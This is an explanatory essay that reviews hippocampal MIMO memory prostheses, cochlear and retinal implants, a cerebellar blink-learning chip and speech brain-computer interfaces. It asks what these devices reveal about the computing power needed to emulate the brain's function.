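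USC's *Neural prosthesis for hippocampal memory function* describes a prosthesis with three components: an array of electrodes that records spikes in CA3, a chip that predicts the spikes of CA1, and a stimulator that delivers the predicted pattern to CA1. Ordinary deep brain stimulation also sends current through electrodes, but it typically repeats a stereotyped train of pulses. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* (2018) distinguishes the two because the prosthesis takes its pattern from the brain's own code.

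### The MIMO model

The predictions come from a MIMO (multi-input, multi-output) model, which predicts the spikes of several neurons from the spikes of several others. Song and colleagues give the equations for the version they used in rats.

They first divide the recording into bins of 2 milliseconds. For each recorded CA3 neuron, numbered n = 1 to N, xₙ(t) is 1 if the neuron spiked in bin t and 0 if it didn't. For a CA1 neuron, y(t) has the same meaning. The full model is a stack of separate models, one for each CA1 neuron, and each of these takes in the spikes of all N input neurons. So each one is a model of a single neuron's firing decision:

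w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε(t)

y(t) = 1 if w(t) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

Here w(t) is the voltage of the CA1 neuron before any spike, and θ is the threshold at which it fires. The voltage has three parts. The spikes arriving from CA3 contribute u(t), the after-effects of the neuron's own earlier spikes contribute a(t), and ε(t) is random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

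Most of the work goes into u(t):

u(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁ₙ(τ) xₙ(t − τ) + Σ k₂ₙ(τ₁, τ₂) xₙ(t − τ₁) xₙ(t − τ₂)

The constant k₀ is the value of u when no spikes arrive. In the first sum, k₁ₙ(τ) is the weight on a spike that input neuron n fired τ bins ago. The sum runs over every input neuron and every lag τ up to M bins, which Song and colleagues set at 2 seconds. The second sum runs over pairs of spikes from the same input neuron, at lags τ₁ and τ₂. Its weight, k₂ₙ(τ₁, τ₂), gives the effect of the pair beyond what the two spikes would do separately. The first sum alone could not represent this effect, because two spikes in quick succession can move a neuron's voltage by more or less than twice as much as one.

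Mathematicians call the sets of weights k₁ₙ and k₂ₙ Volterra kernels. A Volterra series describes a system whose output depends on the history of its input. It adds up the effects of single events, pairs, triples, and so on. Song and colleagues stop at pairs, and they include only pairs of spikes from the same neuron. If two particular CA3 cells have a special joint effect on a CA1 cell, this model can capture it only through the threshold, which two inputs together may reach when neither would alone.

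The model also treats CA3 as the only source of input. It leaves out the direct signals from the entorhinal cortex to CA1, so any influence they have must show up as noise or through their correlation with CA3 activity.

The feedback term has the same form as the first sum:

a(t) = Σ h(τ) y(t − τ)

The kernel h(τ) is the weight on a spike that the CA1 neuron itself fired τ bins ago, where τ ranges from 1 bin to 2 seconds. It lets the model represent, for example, the short period after a spike when the neuron is less likely to fire again.

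In this form, the model has far too many weights to estimate. Two seconds is 1,000 bins, so each first-order kernel has about 1,000 weights. Each second-order kernel has about a million, but half are duplicates because the order of the two spikes doesn't matter. With the 26 CA3 neurons recorded in one of the rats, a model of a single CA1 neuron would need about 13 million weights, but a session of around 100 trials yields only a few hundred thousand bins of data.

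Laguerre basis functions make the problem manageable. These are a fixed family of curves that fade away as the lag increases, the first one smoothly and the later ones with more and more swings above and below zero. Instead of estimating every point of a kernel, the modeller builds its shape by adding a few of these curves together in the right proportions. If bⱼ(τ) is the jth curve, each input's history first reduces to a few running totals:

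vₙⱼ(t) = Σ bⱼ(τ) xₙ(t − τ)

The equation for u then becomes:

u(t) = c₀ + Σ c₁ₙ(j) vₙⱼ(t) + Σ c₂ₙ(i, j) vₙᵢ(t) vₙⱼ(t)

The coefficient c₁ₙ(j) is the weight of curve j in the first-order kernel for input n, and c₂ₙ(i, j) is the weight of the product of curves i and j in the second-order kernel. c₀ equals k₀. The feedback kernel h has its own coefficients, defined the same way. With three curves, for example, each input needs three first-order and six second-order coefficients. The model then needs 234 coefficients for 26 inputs, plus a few for the constant and the feedback, instead of 13 million.

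### Fitting the model and checking it

Because of the noise, the model gives each bin a probability of a spike:

P(t) = 1 − Φ((θ − u(t) − a(t)) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so P(t) is the chance that the noise is large enough to carry the voltage over the threshold. To fit the model, the researchers look for the coefficients that make the recorded CA1 spikes most probable, with a penalty for complexity. They minimise:

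S(c) = −l(c) + λ Σ (‖c₁ₙ‖ + ‖c₂ₙ‖)

Here l(c) is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded spikes. The sum runs over the input neurons, and ‖c₁ₙ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared first-order coefficients for input n, with ‖c₂ₙ‖ defined likewise for the second-order ones. λ sets the weight of the penalty. This penalty, called group LASSO, tends to set whole groups of coefficients to exactly zero, so a CA3 neuron that doesn't help predict a CA1 neuron drops out of that neuron's model. The researchers choose λ by fitting the model on half the data and testing it on the other half. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026), a review of the field, reports that this step cut the number of free parameters about tenfold without loss of accuracy.

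Researchers usually check a fitted model with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. They add up the model's predicted firing rate over each interval between two recorded spikes. If the predictions are right, these totals follow a known distribution, however the rate rose and fell. The test measures the largest gap between the totals' distribution and the known one. The model passes if this gap is within the bounds expected 95% (or sometimes 99%) of the time for a correct model.

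Those bounds don't measure accuracy. The version of the model that Song, Chan and colleagues (2007) described in *Nonlinear dynamic modeling of spike train transformations for hippocampal-cortical prostheses* has become associated with an accuracy of about 95%, but that figure means little unless we know what was counted. A model that passes the test at the 95% level doesn't necessarily predict 95% of the spikes. Predicting 95% of all bins correctly wouldn't be impressive either. A neuron that fires five times a second is silent in 99% of 2-millisecond bins, so a model that never predicted a spike would score 99%.

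Song and colleagues (2014) also object to relying on the test because a model could predict a neuron's spikes perfectly when those spikes have nothing to do with the memory in question, while a rougher prediction could still carry all the information that matters. So they also tested whether a simple classifier could identify from the predicted spikes which lever a rat had just pressed in a two-lever memory task.

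They did this with two rats, using four seconds of activity around each press. The recordings covered 26 and 43 neurons in CA3, and 19 and 17 in CA1. With the recorded CA3 spikes, the classifier identified the lever on every held-out trial in both rats. With the recorded CA1 spikes, it was right 100% of the time in one rat and 91.3% in the other. With the CA1 spikes predicted by the MIMO model, its accuracy was 91% and 87.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The same classifier coefficients worked on real and predicted spikes, which suggests that the model preserved the form of the code as well as its content. One set of MIMO coefficients also worked for both levers, so the model could predict CA1 spikes without being given information about which memory they encoded.

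This is better evidence than a goodness-of-fit test, but it comes from two animals. The memory also had only two possible values, left and right, and a prediction can lose much of the detail and still distinguish between them.

### The chip with 16 inputs and 16 outputs

To serve as an implant, the model has to run on hardware small enough for a moving animal to carry. *A Hippocampal Cognitive Prosthesis* (Berger, Song and colleagues, 2012) outlines a chip for a MIMO model with 16 inputs and 16 outputs. This model consists of 16 single-neuron models, each of which receives the same 16 inputs, for a total of 256 input-output pairs.

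Besides implementing the model, the design amplifies the faint signals from the electrodes and performs spike sorting, which separates the spikes of different neurons near the same electrode by the shape of their pulses. Combined with electrode arrays, it would form a complete system for awake, behaving animals. The numbers match those of the rat implants in the 2014 study, which had eight electrodes in CA3 and eight in CA1 on each side of the brain.

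A rat's CA3 contains about 330,000 principal neurons, the cells that carry its main output, and its CA1 about 420,000, so the device works with a tiny sample. Song and colleagues attribute its success to redundancy, since in a task with two levers a large portion of the neurons carry information about the lever's position, and a few dozen are enough to read it. This redundancy makes it harder to estimate from the chip how much computing power a whole hippocampus would need.

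### Replacing a region that is missing or blocked

The earliest test used a thin slice of hippocampus, which can be kept alive in a dish with many of its connections intact. Berger presented the experiment in a keynote talk, *Implantable biomimetic electronics as neural prostheses for lost memory function* (2008). His group surgically removed CA3 from the slice and replaced it with a microchip model of CA3. The hybrid circuit displayed "normal physiological properties".

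This was a true replacement, since the tissue was gone. Because a slice has no behaviour or memories to test, the experiment could show only that the chip passed on electrical activity normally. The chip also did the job of CA3, whereas the devices in the later trials read activity from a living CA3 and predict the output of CA1.

The MIMO model predicts which response CA1 should produce, but not what current will produce it. The group also used slices to work on this problem. Hsiao, Song and Berger (2013), in *Nonlinear dynamical model based control of in vitro hippocampal output*, used two models in sequence. The first predicts the desired CA1 response from activity in the dentate gyrus, so that the device can bypass a damaged CA3. The second describes how CA1 responds to stimulation, and the researchers run it in reverse to find the stimulation intensity that should give the desired response.

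The central experiment on live animals used the two-lever delayed nonmatch-to-sample task. A rat sees one lever, on the left or the right, and presses it. The lever retracts, and the rat has to poke its nose into a lighted device on the opposite wall until the delay ends. Both levers then appear, and the rat gets a reward for pressing the one it did *not* press before. During the delay, it has to remember only whether it pressed the left or the right lever.

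Berger and colleagues blocked the function of CA1, and the rats could no longer do the task. The researchers then used the MIMO model's predictions to stimulate the hippocampal output in patterns like those they had seen under normal conditions, and the rats could do the task again. *Memory Prosthesis* (2019), a review, reports a success rate of over 90% with the device and under 50% without it. Because there are only two levers, a rat that remembered nothing would be right about half the time.

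This trial comes closer than any other in live animals to what the functional method requires. A program took over from a part of the circuit that had stopped working, and the animal's behaviour recovered. However, three features limit what the program replaced.

The block was chemical, and the 2019 review describes the damage as affecting the connections between CA3 and CA1. The CA1 cells evidently survived, since stimulating them would otherwise have had no effect. The device took over control of when they fired, and the cells still carried the signal onward.

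The researchers also needed recordings of normal CA1 activity to fit the model, because the model is trained to predict that activity. A patient whose CA1 is already damaged could not supply those recordings.

The device helped only with storing the memory. Song and colleagues report that stimulation restored and improved performance when the researchers applied it as the rat pressed the first lever, but not at the moment of choice. The model predicted CA1's spikes accurately in both phases, so accurate prediction was evidently not enough for the stimulation to work.

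### Aiding a hippocampus that still works

Most of the later trials tested whether stimulation could improve a hippocampus that was still at least partly working. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2012), in *A Nonlinear Model for Hippocampal Cognitive Prosthesis*, used the MIMO model in this way to improve rats' performance on the two-lever task. The group had found that the firing pattern as the rat pressed the first lever was "strong" on trials the rat got right and "weak" on trials it got wrong. Stimulation could supply a strong pattern when the rat's own was weak.

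Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013), in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, stimulated untrained "recipient" rats with patterns from trained "donor" rats, and the recipients performed better. Using donor patterns might avoid the need to record from a patient's own healthy tissue. The result is puzzling if the device restores the output of particular cells, because electrodes in two rats do not touch corresponding neurons. Perhaps the code for left and right has a layout that rats share, or perhaps the stimulation does something less specific than the model suggests.

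The group then moved to monkeys and a related task, delayed match-to-sample, in which the animal has to choose the item it saw before. *Distributed encoding of spatial and object categories in primate hippocampal microcircuits* says that MIMO stimulation "facilitated" and "recovered" performance across earlier experiments in the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Both original papers mention facilitation in their titles, but only the 2012 paper on the prefrontal cortex, not the 2013 paper on the hippocampus, also mentions restoration. The monkey work therefore adds little to the rat experiment as a test of replacing the hippocampus, though it shows that the model can work in a primate.

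Human trials became possible because doctors place electrodes deep in the brains of some people with drug-resistant epilepsy for several days to find where their seizures begin. Electrodes that pass through the hippocampus can also record single neurons there. *Nonlinear dynamical modeling of human hippocampal CA3-CA1 functional connectivity for memory prostheses* reports the first nonlinear model of the human hippocampus for a memory prosthesis, fitted to spikes recorded while patients performed two memory tasks. According to the 2026 review of hippocampal prosthetics, tests in eight patients confirmed that the model could predict CA1 spikes from CA3 activity.

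Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, then used the model to control stimulation. They recorded each patient's neurons during a memory task, fitted the model, and in a later session ran it live, so that ongoing CA3 activity determined the pulses sent to CA1. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that memory performance improved by 35 to 37% over baseline. These gains are relative, so a patient who remembered 50 of 100 pictures without stimulation would remember about 68 with a 37% improvement.

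The most useful control was random stimulation. In a follow-up paper, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) state that random pulses in the 2018 trial left performance about the same as no stimulation or made it worse. The 2026 review adds that the random pulses had the same strength and frequency as the patterned ones. So the benefit seems to have depended on the pattern, not on current alone.

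Even so, nobody had blocked CA1, so the patients' hippocampi were still processing the pictures while the device ran, and the stimulation added to CA1's own activity. A gain of 37% is evidence that the model's output resembles a useful memory signal, but it doesn't establish that the model could produce a memory without the surrounding tissue. Other groups have also improved memory without modelling CA3 and CA1. Roeder and colleagues cite a study in which stimulation of the temporal lobe raised recall of word lists by 12 to 25%, but also one in which fixed-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus reduced memory by 20 to 50%.

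Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022) tested patients with and without past head injuries in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*. They argued that a true prosthesis, which the team hopes to build, must replace the output of the hippocampus and related regions. Stimulation that depends on a network may stop working if injury or disease has destroyed enough of it. Brent Roeder told Physics World (*Neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*) that the group wants to find out which methods work best for which people and conditions.

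### Fixed patterns for categories of picture

The 2018 device reinforced memory of whatever picture a patient was looking at, since the model did not use the picture's content. Roeder and colleagues (2024) asked whether stimulation could strengthen memory for a particular kind of content. They enrolled 14 adults with epilepsy, aged 20 to 55, at three hospitals.

The researchers replaced the live MIMO model with a memory decoding model. On the first day of testing, each patient saw pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles while the electrodes recorded hippocampal spikes. The researchers derived the firing pattern associated with each category and removed any elements it shared with the other categories. This left a fixed four-second sequence of pulses for each category and each patient. During stimulation, the device played back the sequence on up to 16 channels, with at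 most 20 pulses per second on each. It did this without reading CA3 or predicting anything, so the trial did not test whether a program can perform CA1's function as signals arrive.

In each trial of the stimulation session, the patient touched a sample picture on a screen, waited three to five seconds, and then picked it out of four pictures. Patients typically made two errors or fewer in 150 trials, so this task was too easy to measure memory. The memory test came 15 to 20 minutes later. Patients saw each sample picture again beside two others and rated how familiar each one was from 0 to 5. A trial counted as correct if the sample scored at least 3 and neither of the other pictures scored higher.

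Some pictures had come with the pulses for their own category, some with the pulses for a different category, and some with no stimulation. Five patients also received random pulses on some trials, and all five did significantly worse on those trials than on trials without stimulation. For the main comparison, the researchers analysed each combination of patient and category separately, and 67 combinations had enough trials to include.

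| Stimulation, compared with none | Memory significantly better | Memory significantly worse | No significant change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern for the picture's own category | 9 | 5 | 53 |
| Pattern for a different category | 7 | 9 | 51 |

Memory changed in 14 of 67 combinations with the matching pattern, or 20.9% (the paper's abstract gives 22.4%), and in 16 with the wrong pattern. If the patterns carried the content of each category, the wrong one should have done clearly worse, but the difference is small. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns were less specific than they intended. They suggest that pictures in different categories may share features such as colour, and that patients may attend to something other than the intended subject, such as the iceberg in a picture of a penguin.

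The best results came from the six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Among them, the matching pattern improved memory in nine combinations of patient and category and worsened it in two, while the wrong pattern produced as many improvements as declines. None of the four patients with intact memory and stimulation on both sides improved in any category. The method may help people who have the most room to improve, but one patient accounts for four of the nine improvements and another for two. With all categories counted together, three of the 14 patients did better with the matching pattern and four did worse.

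The samples were also very small. On average, a patient had only six or seven trials with the matching pattern in each category, and ten or eleven without stimulation. Roeder and colleagues calculate a statistical power of about 10%, meaning that each comparison had about a one in ten chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Significant results from such small samples also tend to exaggerate the true effect. Roeder and colleagues point out that hospital patients cannot sit through ten times as many trials, and that similar studies have the same problem.

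### From two levers to everyday memories

The fixed patterns may have had difficulty partly because the code for a category is hard to find. Later work from the USC group, *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2024), concentrates on reading the code, without stimulation. It reports that a classifier can identify a picture's category from the spikes of human CA3 and CA1 neurons on a single trial, both when a patient first sees the picture and when the patient picks it out again. Older methods often had to average over many trials. The study suggests that the hippocampus sorts objects into categories because there are far too many possible objects to encode each one separately.

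A device that helped with daily life would have to handle much more than five categories. Song and colleagues wrote in 2014 that a practical prosthesis would probably need to record from more neurons, stimulate through more electrodes and use more powerful models. They also wanted experiments with many kinds of events and several senses, because a model can learn only the memories in its training data. In people, the recordings still depend on electrodes that doctors remove after locating the seizures. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes current approaches to memory as "still largely exploratory". Someone whose hippocampus can no longer supply a healthy pattern would need one from elsewhere, and Roeder and colleagues plan to test whether a pattern from one patient can help another, as it did in rats.

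## What a working prosthesis shows about the computation it replaces

The MIMO model that restored the rats' memory needs very little hardware. Qiao, Han and colleagues (2018), in *ASIC Implementation of a Nonlinear Dynamical Model for Hippocampal Prosthesis*, put it on a chip with a core of 0.122 square millimetres. The chip drew 84.4 microwatts, and the brain uses about 240,000 times as much power. These figures don't by themselves show that the tissue the chip replaces computes little, or that matching the rest of the brain would take little computing power.

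If the chip predicts 16 neurons, as the group's earlier design did, it uses about 5 microwatts per neuron. The brain uses 20 watts for 1e11 neurons, or 2e-10 watts per neuron, which is roughly 26,000 times less. Power is a poor measure of how much arithmetic a chip does, since Qiao and colleagues cut power by 24%, and core area by 85%, just by changing the chip's architecture. But the comparison suggests that the chip uses so little power mainly because it models so few neurons.

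A complete device also has to sort the spikes it records by neuron, which the brain doesn't need to do because each axon carries the spikes of one neuron. *Design of a Hippocampal Cognitive Prosthesis Chip* (2022) describes a chip with 16 recording channels, the model, and 8 stimulation channels on 3 square millimetres of silicon. Its spike sorting uses 19 microwatts per channel, or about 300 microwatts in total, which is more than three times what Qiao's chip uses.

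### What the inference assumes

The device has to replace the tissue's function, and the hippocampal trials mostly don't meet this condition. In the rats with a blocked CA1, the surviving CA1 cells still carried the signal onward, and in the patients the hippocampus was still working. Stimulation can also help memory in ways that have little to do with the model's output. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* lists bypassing damaged areas, enhancing activity at synapses, and promoting cell repair and the growth of new neurons as ways it could help. If a device works by making weak synapses respond more strongly, we can't use the amount of arithmetic it does to estimate how much computation those synapses perform. The pattern of the pulses probably mattered in the patients, but that doesn't tell us how much of the benefit came from it.

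The device also has to cover enough of the tissue. In one of the rats that Song and colleagues studied, the model predicted the activity of 19 CA1 neurons, about one in 22,000. That was enough for a task with two levers, where many neurons carry the same information. If neurons carry different information in other situations, a replacement would need far more outputs.

The task is also computationally very easy, since the rat has to remember only one bit. A device with a switch on each lever and two stored pulse patterns might have passed the same test with almost no arithmetic. The later trial in patients used stored patterns in much this way, though with weaker results. Without a comparison against such a device, the rat experiment can't show how much of the MIMO model's computation the task required.

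Finally, the rest of the brain must not take over part of the missing tissue's job. If people or animals learn to use a poor signal from the device, other brain tissue is doing some of the computation, and the device's computing power understates what the function requires. This matters less for the rats, which had little time to adapt, than for people who wear implants for years.

### Counting the arithmetic in a MIMO model

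Suppose someone ignored these problems and scaled up the model anyway. The calculation here is an illustration, not a published estimate. It uses Song and colleagues' bins of 2 milliseconds, 16 inputs, and three Laguerre curves per input. Each input then needs three first-order coefficients and six second-order ones, so a model of one output neuron has:

16 × 3 + 16 × 6 = 144 coefficients

In each bin, the program multiplies every coefficient by the matching quantity from the input's history and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per coefficient, or 288 FLOP. There are 500 bins in a second:

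288 × 500 ≈ 1.4e5 FLOP/s per neuron

For 1e11 neurons, the total is about 1.4e16 FLOP/s. This falls within Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, but the agreement is little evidence that the estimate is right, because it assumes 16 inputs per neuron, a number set by the device's design. A real neuron may have 10,000 synapses, and with that many inputs the total would be 625 times higher, or about 9e18 FLOP/s, which is above that range.

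The result also depends on including only pairs of spikes from the same input neuron. If the model also included pairs from different inputs, the number of coefficients would grow with the square of the number of inputs.

| Inputs per neuron | Pairs of spikes included | Coefficients per neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Same input only | 144 | 1.4e5 | 1.4e16 |
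| 16 | All pairs | 1,224 | 1.2e6 | 1.2e17 |
| 10,000 | Same input only | 90,000 | 9e7 | 9e18 |
| 10,000 | All pairs | 4.5e8 | 4.5e11 | 4.5e22 |

The highest figure is about three million times the lowest and well above 1e21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks the brain is unlikely to need. The success of the hippocampal device shows that a model like the one in the first row was good enough for a two-lever task when the surrounding tissue was alive, but it doesn't help us choose between the rows.

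Some of this arithmetic is probably unnecessary. If sparse fitting cut the coefficients tenfold, as it did in the group's own models, the first row would fall to around 1.4e15. Nobody knows what fraction of the coefficients would remain in a model with 10,000 inputs. The calculation also uses every coefficient in every bin, whether or not a spike has arrived, which comes to 9,000 FLOP per second for each synapse with 10,000 inputs. Carlsmith counts work only when a spike arrives, which gives at most 100 FLOP per second for each synapse. He acknowledges that this choice matters a lot, because one FLOP per synapse every millisecond would come to 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s for the brain.

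Other omissions make the count too low. The program must filter each input's spikes through the Laguerre curves and multiply the results in pairs. It can do this once per input and share the results among all the neurons that receive that input, so this adds little in a large network. Feedback from the neuron's own spikes adds three coefficients if it also uses three curves. The model also needs random noise, which Qiao's chip generates in a separate module.

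The most serious omission is learning. Researchers fit the coefficients before the device runs, while the hippocampus keeps changing its synapses as the animal gains experience. Carlsmith argues that an estimate of the computing power needed for everything the brain can do has to include learning, because the brain can learn new tasks.

### Cochlear implants

Cochlear implants are the most successful neural prostheses, and they show how much the brain can do with a poor signal. The cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, separates sound by frequency and sends each band along its own fibres of the auditory nerve. An implant does this crudely with a row of electrodes.

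The first clinical cochlear implant sent the whole sound wave through one channel without separating its frequencies, according to the review *Neural Prosthetics*. Users couldn't understand speech with it, but the rhythm and loudness helped them recognise everyday sounds and read lips. *From Physical Replacement to Biological Symbiosis* reports that implants with several channels, with pulses timed so that the channels don't interfere, raised sentence recognition in quiet surroundings from under 10% to over 80%.

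The signal from an implant is still very coarse. *Musical Sound Quality as a Function of the Number of Channels* reports that implants have up to 12 to 22 electrodes, but that older studies found only 5 to 10 independent channels, because current from each electrode spreads into the areas its neighbours stimulate. *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* reports that a normal ear has about 3,500 sound-detecting hair cells and 50 to 100 independent channels. Many implant users can therefore understand most sentences with about a tenth of the normal number of channels.

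The listener's brain is what understands speech, and it can use its knowledge of the language to fill in what the implant leaves out. An implant user's success therefore doesn't show that a tenth of the cochlea's processing is enough to understand speech. The brain also has to learn to interpret the new signal. *Cortical Plasticity after Cochlear Implantation* reports that users often improve most in the first three months. Their results depend on how long they were deaf before the operation and on whether they lost their hearing before or after they acquired language. Two people with the same implant can therefore get very different results, so a test score measures the implant and the brain together.

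Someone who tested cochlear implants only on sentences in a quiet room would underestimate what the cochlea does, because users have more trouble with harder listening tasks. *A Site-Selection Strategy Based on Polarity Sensitivity for Cochlear Implants* reports that even the most successful users understand speech much less well in background noise than people with normal hearing do. Most users also find music difficult. Experiments suggest that listeners with normal hearing need 32 to 64 non-overlapping channels to pick out pitch from the frequencies in a sound.

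Poor results are an equally unreliable guide to computing power, since a prosthesis can fail because of its electrodes even when its processor is more than powerful enough. The study of polarity sensitivity suggests several possible reasons why users struggle, including which nerve cells have survived, how widely the current spreads, and where the surgeon placed the electrodes. Better noise-removal software has shown promise, but large differences between users remain.

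### Retinal implants

The PRIMA implant treats people who have lost their central vision to geographic atrophy, an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration that kills the retina's light-sensitive cells. A surgeon places a silicon chip, 2 millimetres square with 378 pixels, under the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses captures the scene, and the glasses project it onto the chip in near-infrared light. Each pixel converts the light into pulses of current.

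*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 38 people received the implant and 32 completed the tests a year later. Of those 32, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before surgery. The average gain with the glasses was 24.5 letters, and 27 of the 32 used the device at home to read letters, numbers or words. A questionnaire on how much poor vision affected their lives did not show a change, although the trial was too small to detect one reliably. The trial had no control group, and the implant's developer, Science Corporation, helped fund it and analysed the data.

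The implant replaces very little of the retina's computation. Its pixels do the job of the light-sensitive cells and stimulate the bipolar cells, which are next in the chain. The rest of the retina then processes the signal and sends it to the brain. The trial's success is therefore almost no evidence about whether Moravec's estimate or those from deep-network models are closer to the computing power needed to match the retina.

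Some of the improvement also came from zoom, which the eye doesn't have. Without it, the participants' average acuity was 20/417, the limit set by the size of the pixels. With zoom of up to 12 times and other image processing, they could read print as small as 20/42. This is very useful to a patient, but a reading test can't separate the benefit of the restored vision from that of the magnification.

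The share of participants who had gained at least ten letters rose from 20 of 35 at six months to 26 of 32 at twelve months. Their vision without the glasses did not change, so they probably became better at using the device. Their brains may have adapted to the signal, they may have learned to use the zoom and brightness settings, or both.

But adaptation has limits. Ho, Shmakov and Palanker (2020), in *Decoding network-mediated retinal response to electrical stimulation*, note that earlier PRIMA patients were slower than healthy people viewing images with equally coarse pixels, which suggests that coarse pixels were not the only problem. To look for other differences, they recorded how ganglion cells in rat retinas responded to light and to electrical stimulation.

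In 2012, Sheila Nirenberg and Chethan Pandarinath used an encoder that tries to convert an image into the pattern of pulses that a healthy retina would send to the brain. The review *Development of visual Neuroprostheses* contrasts this with most visual prostheses, which copy only the retina's ability to detect light. In preliminary experiments on mice, the encoder helped far more than higher resolution alone would, but as of 2018 nobody had shown the same in a human trial.

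This encoder is a much better case for the functional method than PRIMA, because it takes over the processing between the light-sensitive cells and the optic nerve. To estimate computing power from it, one would still have to know how much of normal vision it restores.

Sending the right code is also difficult in practice, and *Implications of Neural Plasticity in Retinal Prosthesis* calls it perhaps the hardest challenge in restoring normal sight. Even if a program has correctly computed which cells should fire, currents from several electrodes can combine in unpredictable ways. *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation* describes a laboratory prototype that delivers a rapid series of simple pulses, choosing each one to bring the image that could be reconstructed from the cells' responses closer to the real image. In macaque and rat retinas outside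 the body, this worked substantially better than a fixed conversion from brightness to current. The extra arithmetic compensates for the limitations of the electrodes, so counting it as part of the retina's computation would make the estimate too high.

### A cerebellar prosthesis that learned a reflex

The cleanest replacement of a brain circuit so far involves a much simpler function, learning to blink at a sound. If an experimenter repeatedly plays a tone and then blows a puff of air at an animal's eye, the animal learns to blink when it hears the tone. If the experimenter then keeps playing the tone without the puff, the animal gradually stops blinking at it. Damage to a particular circuit in the cerebellum permanently prevents this learning.

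*A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System* (Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues, 2014) and *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis* (Hogri, Bamford and colleagues, 2015) describe experiments that connected artificial versions of this circuit to anaesthetised rats. Several researchers worked on both studies. The anaesthetic stopped the rats from learning the blink themselves, so any blink they made came from the device.

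The device records from two groups of neurons that normally send signals to the cerebellum, one for the tone and one for the puff. When it detects the tone, it starts a signal that gradually fades:

1. The model multiplies the fading signal by a weight, w. When the result drops below a threshold, the device stimulates the nerve cells or fibres that make the rat blink.
2. If the puff arrives during the tone, w decreases. The signal then reaches the threshold sooner on the next trial, so the blink comes earlier.
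3. If the tone comes without the puff, w increases, and the blink is delayed or disappears.
4. Once the device has triggered a blink, it briefly ignores the puff signal. This stops w from falling further and keeps the blink close to the expected time of the puff.

The weight is the only number that learning changes, and it represents the strength of synapses on Purkinje cells, the output cells of the cerebellum's outer layer.

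Hogri and colleagues tested a chip with one such artificial synapse in three rats. The puff came 300 milliseconds after the start of the tone. These are the results for the last third of training:

| Rat | Tones detected | Puffs detected | Trials with a learned blink | Average time from tone to blink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 71% | 93% | 45.2% | 313 ms |
| 20 | 40% | 29% | 22.5% | 342 ms |
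| 21 | 55% | 43% | 50% | 169 ms |

Normal rats don't blink on every trial either. The differences between the three rats seem to come mostly from how well the device detected the signals. In rat 15, the researchers recorded the puff signal at an earlier point in its path, where it was easier to detect. In rat 21, the device falsely detected a puff almost once a second, which pushed w too low and made the blinks come too early. Slow changes in background activity caused a related problem, so Herreros and colleagues revised the learning rule and tested the new version on recordings.

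In some respects, this experiment is better evidence than the hippocampal trials. The chip learned the response from scratch and produced it without help from the rat's own cerebellum. Hogri and colleagues point out that earlier hippocampal devices reproduced behaviour the animals had already learned. They also found no sign that changes in the rat's brain made the signals easier to detect during training, so adaptation by the brain probably doesn't explain the result.

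But the function is so small that the model would need only about 1e4 FLOP/s even at a thousand updates a second, not counting the work of detecting the signals. Each update changes one fading signal, multiplies it by a weight and checks a threshold, which might take ten operations. Scaling this estimate up would require knowing what share of the cerebellum's many similar circuits is needed for one blink, which is Carlsmith's wheelbarrow problem again.

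The chip doesn't reproduce even this reflex exactly. A trained rat starts to blink 100 to 200 milliseconds before the puff, so its eye is most fully closed when the puff arrives. The chip's design makes the blink start at about the same time as the puff. The researchers also set the chip to learn in about 60 trials, whereas a rat needs 300 to 500.

### Movement and speech interfaces

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a 45-year-old man with paralysis and severely impaired speech from ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a program turns the recorded neural activity into words on a screen. He can also move a cursor by imagining movements of his right hand.

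The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that one participant with ALS reached 97.5% accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary over more than eight months. Another system decoded a median of 78 words per minute, but got 25% of them wrong. An earlier system decoded 62 words per minute, with an error rate of 9.1% for a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% for a 125,000-word vocabulary.

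None of these systems replaces a brain circuit. The user's brain still decides what to say, chooses the words and plans the movements, but its connection to the muscles is lost. The program works out what the brain has already planned. The amount of computation it uses therefore measures how hard it is to read speech from 256 electrodes, not how much computation is needed to produce speech.

The results may still be indirect evidence about how much computing power the brain's work requires. If a few hundred electrodes can recover a sentence, many neurons in the motor cortex probably carry overlapping information. Carlsmith cites evidence that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, and he thinks this could mean that models of every neuron use far more computation than necessary. But a complex process can produce a simple output, as when a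 long calculation has a single-digit answer.

### What would count as strong evidence

We would learn much more from a prosthesis about the computing power needed if researchers first silenced or removed a whole region and then had the device drive the next region directly. A convincing experiment would remove tissue, as in Berger's slice experiment, and use the memory task from the rat experiment.

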